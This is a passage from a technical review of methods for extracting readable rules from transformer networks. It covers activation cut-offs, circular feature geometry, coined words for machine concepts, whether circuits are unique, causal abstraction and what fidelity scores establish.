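| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
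| Above 0 but below 0.3 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | All others |

If any activation above zero counts as "on", the latent is on for 275 texts, including 90 of the 100 that mention a Canadian city. The label "mentions a Canadian city" then has a precision of 90/100, or 0.90, and a recall of 90/275, or 0.33. Raising the cut-off lowers precision and raises recall. It also changes which label fits best:

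| Cut-off | "Canadian city": precision | "Canadian city": recall | "Canadian city": F1 | "About Canada": precision | "About Canada": recall | "About Canada": F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

At a cut-off of zero, "about Canada" is clearly the better label. At 0.3 the two labels are nearly tied, and at 0.6 "Canadian city" is better. The right cut-off depends on how the rest of the network uses the latent, so we can't choose it from the data alone. If a later unit needs only a small contribution from this latent to turn on, its condition is in effect "about Canada". If it needs a large contribution, its condition is closer to "mentions a Canadian city". The same latent may therefore need different predicates in different rules.

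Researchers mostly choose a cut-off by convention. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, and the fuzzing tests that Chen examined mark tokens at 30% or more of the highest activation in the excerpt. Bushnaq and colleagues had a better reason for their cut-off of 0.1. When they ignored parameter components whose estimated importance was below it, a language model became much better at spotting intruders, while the decomposed model's performance barely changed. The weak values were therefore mostly noise that a rule could leave out. The same check would work for latents, by setting activations below the cut-off to zero and measuring how much the network's predictions worsen.

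### Circles and curves

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. For one group in GPT-2 and one in Mistral 7B, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Other groups gave the same result for the months.

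Their definition of a truly multidimensional feature excludes groups that are only collections of simpler features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. A circle can't be split in either way. A point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which aren't independent because when one is 1 the other must be 0, and which do occur together because both are non-zero at most angles. Real features meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how close each one comes. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

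A circle representing the days of the week would be hard to describe with yes-or-no rules if every point on it meant something, for instance if a point between Monday and Tuesday stood for Monday night. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether every point does, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model were switching between seven separate states.

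Time of day had its own direction, almost at right angles to the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. In almost 50,000 short excerpts from the web, the activations formed seven clusters, with few activations between them.

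This helps rule extraction, since seven predicates such as "the day is Monday" cover the feature fairly well. It also shows that a smooth curve drawn through known examples can suggest intermediate meanings that the model doesn't use. But using the circle still makes the rules shorter. With separate predicates, adding zero to six days to a weekday takes 49 rules, one for each combination of day and number, whereas a single rule with variables can express the whole pattern as "move that many places around the circle".

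Position in a line of text is a harder case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the activation with the average for a different count, in these six dimensions alone, changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good probe score doesn't rule out a curved representation.

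Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. These are readable predicates, but they make poor rules. The model has to compute whether the next word fits, which depends on the line width, the character count and the length of the word. If the width had ten features too, the rules would have to cover up to 100 pairs of features, and many pairs would not determine whether the word fits. For example, if the count is 35 to 55 in a line of 50 characters, there may or may not be room for "aluminum".

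The geometric account is much shorter. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width at a particular distance, which makes attention strong when about that many characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra pieces and interactions that come from describing the mechanism with separate features. But finding the geometric description took a lot of research time and required knowing which quantity to plot, and Gurnee and colleagues expect this to be difficult for concepts that are harder to quantify.

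### Concepts without names

A latent may also track something for which people have no word. The best evidence comes from games. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and which people still can't fully explain. The paper also describes work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

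It is much harder to show that a language model has such concepts, because a latent can be hard to label for other reasons. It might mix several meanings, or the dictionary might have split a familiar feature badly. Zhang's predicates couldn't describe 13 to 20% of the Othello latents, perhaps because those latents need long rules rather than because the predicates lack a concept. Liu and Deng also point out that a latent can influence where the next attention layer attends from a given position, or how much attention that position receives, without being tied to any recognisable word.

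Researchers disagree about what to do when ordinary labels fail, and each proposal would give a rule writer a different kind of predicate.

### Inventing words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, as they do for anything they need to discuss often. To demonstrate this, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector. For example, they trained a word for what the model itself rates as a good response, then used it in prompts to see what kind of response the model prefers.

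Hewitt and colleagues defend coining new words for models' concepts against two objections. The first is that existing words are enough, since a long description can cover any new concept. They accept that this may be possible but compare it to describing a house each time because we lack the word "house". The second is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to move further away from human concepts. They also think that a new word guards against wishful thinking, because a label such as "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the model's concept matches theirs.

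A new word would keep extracted rules short and could appear in many of them. But it only helps readers who have learned what it means, and naming a latent doesn't provide a way to decide whether a text fits the name. The trained words also start from examples of behaviour, so nothing links them to a particular latent or head.

A model can sometimes help define a word it has learned. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asked models about their learned words, such as what kinds of responses a word describes. One word had been trained to produce wrong answers, and the model described it as giving incorrect answers. Not every question worked for every word.

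### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe each activation in free text instead of giving it a fixed label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The rebuilt vectors explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

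This objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, since the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. They also edited the description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, which was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The description mentioned a rabbit, which they changed to a mouse throughout. They then turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

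The main weakness is that the descriptions can contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a reference to a specific historical source that does not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. This suggests that a rule writer could use "the text concerns Korean history" but should distrust anything more specific.

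These descriptions can express combinations and shades of meaning that no fixed list of labels contains. But a rule must apply the same predicate to many inputs, and each activation gets its own description. Someone would have to decide which phrases in different descriptions state the same condition, then test when that condition holds. The descriptions also don't show which part of the activation a later layer uses.

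In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep one label per latent. They add the latent's direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to produce the label, without showing the model any example texts. After training on 48,000 labelled latents from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of latents in three test sets. For the best model trained on a late layer, agreement was only 26.7%, 51.5% and 24.5%.

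Labelling a new dictionary this way takes little compute, and the method might also help to name joint conditions. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing" together, the model produced "river overflow". However, they trained and tested the model on labels that came from each latent's strongest examples. Agreement with those labels doesn't show that a new label is correct, and the model can reproduce their errors. The method also doesn't provide a cut-off or list exceptions.

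### Reading the meaning from the weights

Liu and Deng's method uses the model's weights instead of examples. It compares the direction a latent reads with the model's word vectors to find which words tend to activate the latent, and it also finds which words the latent makes more likely. These correspond to the "if" and "then" parts of a rule, which most labels don't separate.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents read directions that match a coherent group of words, but almost none write such directions. By the last layer, more than half write them and almost none read them. In the middle layers, words are a poor guide to either part of the rule, what a latent reads or what it writes, presumably because latents there depend on features that earlier layers computed.

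Weights don't depend on which texts someone happened to sample. But this method gives predicates only about words. The share of latents that qualify (about a quarter in Gemma 2) also depends on where the cut-offs are set, because the three measures of coherence vary smoothly, with no natural dividing line. Liu and Deng set the cut-offs at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Moving them changed the share but mostly preserved the pattern across layers.

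### Choosing the concepts in advance

The last option is to start with predicates that people already understand and look for them in the network, as Zhang did for Othello. Probes do this for language models using texts labeled by whether they fit a predicate, so the predicate has a clear meaning and anyone can measure the probe's precision and recall at every cut-off. This may be enough for someone who needs to know, for instance, whether a model uses a patient's age.

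As Meng and colleagues note, such a search depends on people's guesses about which concepts to look for, so it can't explain every latent in a dictionary. A probe can also succeed on a property that the network never uses, so Shi and colleagues place claims based on probes near the bottom of their scale of claims about features.

The work on line breaks shows that a sensible guess about which quantities a model represents can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by probing for quantities they had chosen themselves, and made little progress. They later realised that the model cleanly represents different quantities, which they found only after looking at the learned features. Several of those features were easy to name.

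## Is there one correct set of rules to recover?

Gurnee and colleagues could describe line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku either with ten overlapping features or with a single curve. The curve is a much shorter description, but the features aren't wrong. Most work on rule extraction assumes that a network follows some definite set of rules and that better methods will get closer to it. Researchers questioned this assumption long before transformers existed, and several recent results give more precise reasons to doubt it.

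### The dispute of 1988

In the 1980s, most computer models of human thought applied explicit rules to symbols. Connectionists proposed networks of simple units instead. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that such a network "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description". In his view, each everyday concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The equations for the units are exact, but any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

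One of his examples is a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. A person describes this task with words such as "go" and "went", whereas the network represents each word with many sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Rules about those features might be exact, but few people could read them.

Smolensky accepted that hard rules can describe what a network does under ideal conditions, but he argued that the network itself balances many soft constraints, so its behaviour will sometimes depart from the rules. Suppose a network chooses a plural verb when a total is positive. A plural subject adds 3.5 to the total, and each singular noun between the subject and the verb subtracts 1. The rule "the verb agrees with its subject" then holds with up to three such nouns and fails with four or more. Adding one exception corrects the rule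 here, but with hundreds of unequal contributions, the list of exceptions would soon be longer than the rule itself.

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought requires symbols that combine into larger structures. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property philosophers call systematicity. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same three parts in a different order. A network could carry out such operations, but in their view it would then be only the hardware for a symbolic system. McLaughlin presents the argument in *Systematicity redux* as a dilemma for connectionists: either their theory fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one. Smolensky explicitly rejected the idea that networks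 merely implement symbolic programs.

Both sides were arguing about human minds, but their views suggest different predictions for rule extraction. If a transformer implements symbolic rules, an exact and fairly short set of rules exists, and errors in the extracted rules come from poor methods. If Smolensky's view applies, every readable set of rules will leave some errors that only features below the level of ordinary concepts can explain.

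The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the task. The decompiled program for copying is short and exact, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view. The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B fit Smolensky's description better, because the model's answer depends on small differences between the totals of many partial rules. Extraction experiments can't easily refute either view, because a failure could always be the fault of the method, and a success on one narrow task shows little about the rest of a model.

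### Sixteen circuits for one output

Even if a network follows rules, the usual tests may not single out one set. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that circuits and algorithms have a many-to-many relationship. Several circuits in the same small network can reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms can fit the network equally well. One algorithm can also match several parts of the network's activation space, with a perfect score each time.

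*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. One component computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute "x₁ XOR x₂", and one always gives 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

A circuit keeps some of the components and sets the others to zero. Of the 64 possible selections, 16 give the right output on every input. One of them yields the rule "the output is x₂", and another yields "the output is x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂)". A natural response is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", and these narrow the choice by different amounts:

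| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

Only the strictest requirement leaves a single circuit, and that depends partly on which components this network happens to have. If it instead had three components for x₁ and one for "x₁ XOR x₂", its output would still be x₂, but three different pairs of components would tie for the smallest circuit.

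Similar problems affect the tests that researchers apply to language models. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the criteria that Wang and colleagues had proposed for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. They found that a circuit can meet the formal standards for being faithful, complete and minimal, and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied stricter statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees. Smolensky might have expected this difference, although imperfect methods for finding circuits would produce the same result.

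### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions ought to be a harder test of a proposed algorithm than outputs alone. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

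Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. The algorithm answers with the other person's name. If we replace the variable with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm answers "Kristi". To do the same in the network, the researchers pass the activation vector through the map and replace the part assigned to the variable with the same part from the other sentence. They then reverse the map and let the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

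The map has to be reversible, but nothing in the definition requires it to be simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
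- The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The theorem works because this condition gives each input unique activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table from activations to inputs, and so to the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the reversed map only has to produce some activation vector that leads to the required answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

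In practice, even the last condition was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. At every model size, the maps scored 100% even when the model had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. In the random models, the algorithm must have come from the map, because the network didn't have it.

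One reply is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as they should in a good test. A linear map can also handle the circle that represents the days of the week, because the circle lies in a plane and the map can assign the whole plane to one variable. But nobody has shown that networks store every variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their preference for linear maps here. Some linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

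Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and gives no reason to expect that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. The result therefore undermines any claim that rests on a perfect score from a flexible map, but claims about simple maps that also work on unfamiliar inputs could still hold.

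### The cost of finding the best circuit

Preferring the smallest circuit is useful only if someone can find it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so an exhaustive search would have to consider 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, sets of heads. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for ordinary multilayer networks. A method that solved every case of these versions quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Many versions stay hard even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer, or if certain properties of the network or circuit are small.

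These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general. But nobody can yet describe trained networks precisely enough to prove that they avoid the hard cases, so a researcher who finds a small circuit usually can't show that no smaller one exists.

Weaker goals take much less computation. Suppose a network has 1,000 components in a fixed order, and the whole network works but an empty circuit doesn't. We remove the first 500 components and check the rest. If the remaining circuit works, we remove more, and if it doesn't, we put some back. If we halve the range each time, we need about ten checks to find a working circuit in which the next component is essential. This circuit is quasi-minimal, but it may still contain hundreds of components that do nothing. For the method that Hadad and colleagues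 use to find locally minimal circuits, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of components, so 1,000 components could take on the order of a million checks.

Hadad and colleagues also make each check stricter. Researchers normally compare a circuit with the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the two into one larger network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a continuous region. They can prove the same for every value that the removed parts would take on such inputs. In their experiments on vision models, tiny changes were enough to break circuits found by sampling. Such proofs rule out circuits that agree with the network only at the sampled points, but they don't narrow down the 16 circuits in the XOR example, which all agree with the network on every input.

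### Stricter requirements

We could instead ask for the shortest description of the network's behaviour, whether or not it is a circuit, but which description is shortest depends on the language we choose for writing the rules. Parity, for example, is long as if-then rules but short as an automaton. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask what kind of description should be short. A short description of the outputs can also omit much of the computation. In the XOR example, it omits four components that are active on some inputs but cancel out.

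A more informative test is Bushnaq and colleagues' requirement that the output stay the same under every ablation of unneeded components. The single-component circuit for x₂ fails this test because switching one of the x₁ components back on changes the output to "x₁ XOR x₂". The only circuits that pass are the one with all five non-constant components and the whole network. The smallest passing circuit is therefore unique, but it is large because the network computes several things that cancel.

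But this requirement doesn't always lead to one answer. In the earlier example, a main part adds 1 to the correct answer's score, and a backup adds 1 only when the main part hasn't. A circuit with just one of these parts gives the right total whether the other is on or off. Both one-part circuits therefore pass, and both are as small as possible, but neither expresses the accurate description, which is that either part is enough.

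Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, since otherwise it couldn't be divided into separate parts. They say in a footnote that calling components the "ground truth" would first require accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their components differed between training runs, so their method has not yet produced a unique answer in practice.

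Sun and Toneva suggest looking for a class of equivalent descriptions rather than a single one. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two lists of the same rules in a different order would then be the same interpretation, while a procedure that sorts numbers and one that counts them would differ even if they always gave the same answer.

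Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from activations. They create variants of a model by changing parts outside its known circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the model's activations are closer to its variant's than to a second model's. If the two models share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

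Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting transformer averaged 0.01. The method therefore distinguished the algorithms even though all the models solved the task with at least 96% accuracy.

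The results for trained models are harder to interpret. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. But models in one family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The method also needs a circuit to start from, and it shows only whether two models share an interpretation, so someone still has to work out the rules for one of them.

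### What a high fidelity score establishes

Suppose that an extracted set of rules agrees with a transformer on 99% of inputs. Shi and colleagues define six levels of claim about a feature, which help to show how much this score supports. Here are the levels for the feature "the text mentions a Canadian city":

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | The activations carry some information about whether the text mentions a Canadian city |
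| 2. Accessible | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear probe, can read the feature accurately |
| 3. Identified | We have found the feature's own direction, and not merely one that correlates with it |
| 4. Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the route we described |
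| 6. Predictive | Our account correctly predicts the results of new interventions |

Evidence for one level doesn't always establish the levels below it. Shi and colleagues note, for example, that a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its computation. Such a reconstruction satisfies level 4 but not level 6.

Fidelity is closest to level 4, but the rules replace the whole network instead of one layer's activations. It supports this replacement only for inputs like those in the test, so the rules can still fail on rare combinations such as Canadian cities with Python code.

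A high fidelity score is also weak evidence for level 1. If "mentions a Canadian city" helps predict the network's answers, the activations that produce those answers must carry some information about whether the text mentions one, but not necessarily enough for level 2. For a rule such as "if the text mentions a Canadian city or is in French, give answer A", the network might store only whether at least one condition holds. Fidelity provides no evidence for level 3, because measuring it doesn't involve any direction in the network.

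Levels 5 and 6 require interventions, and the XOR example shows why one successful intervention isn't enough. The rule "the output is x₂", read from a single component, has perfect fidelity. Flipping that component also flips the output, as the rule predicts. But flipping one of the x₁ components flips the output too, which a description with only one component gives no reason to expect. Similarly, the flexible maps for the Pythia models passed the kind of intervention they were trained on but failed with new names. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket-closing is a better example for rule extraction to follow, because it correctly predicted a mistake they had not yet observed.

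The same approach can help when two sets of rules have equal fidelity. A researcher can look for an intervention on which they make different predictions and then carry it out on the network. If the predictions differ, at most one set is right about that part of the computation. If no possible intervention would make their predictions differ, the two sets only express the same computation differently, and the choice depends on which one people find easier to use.
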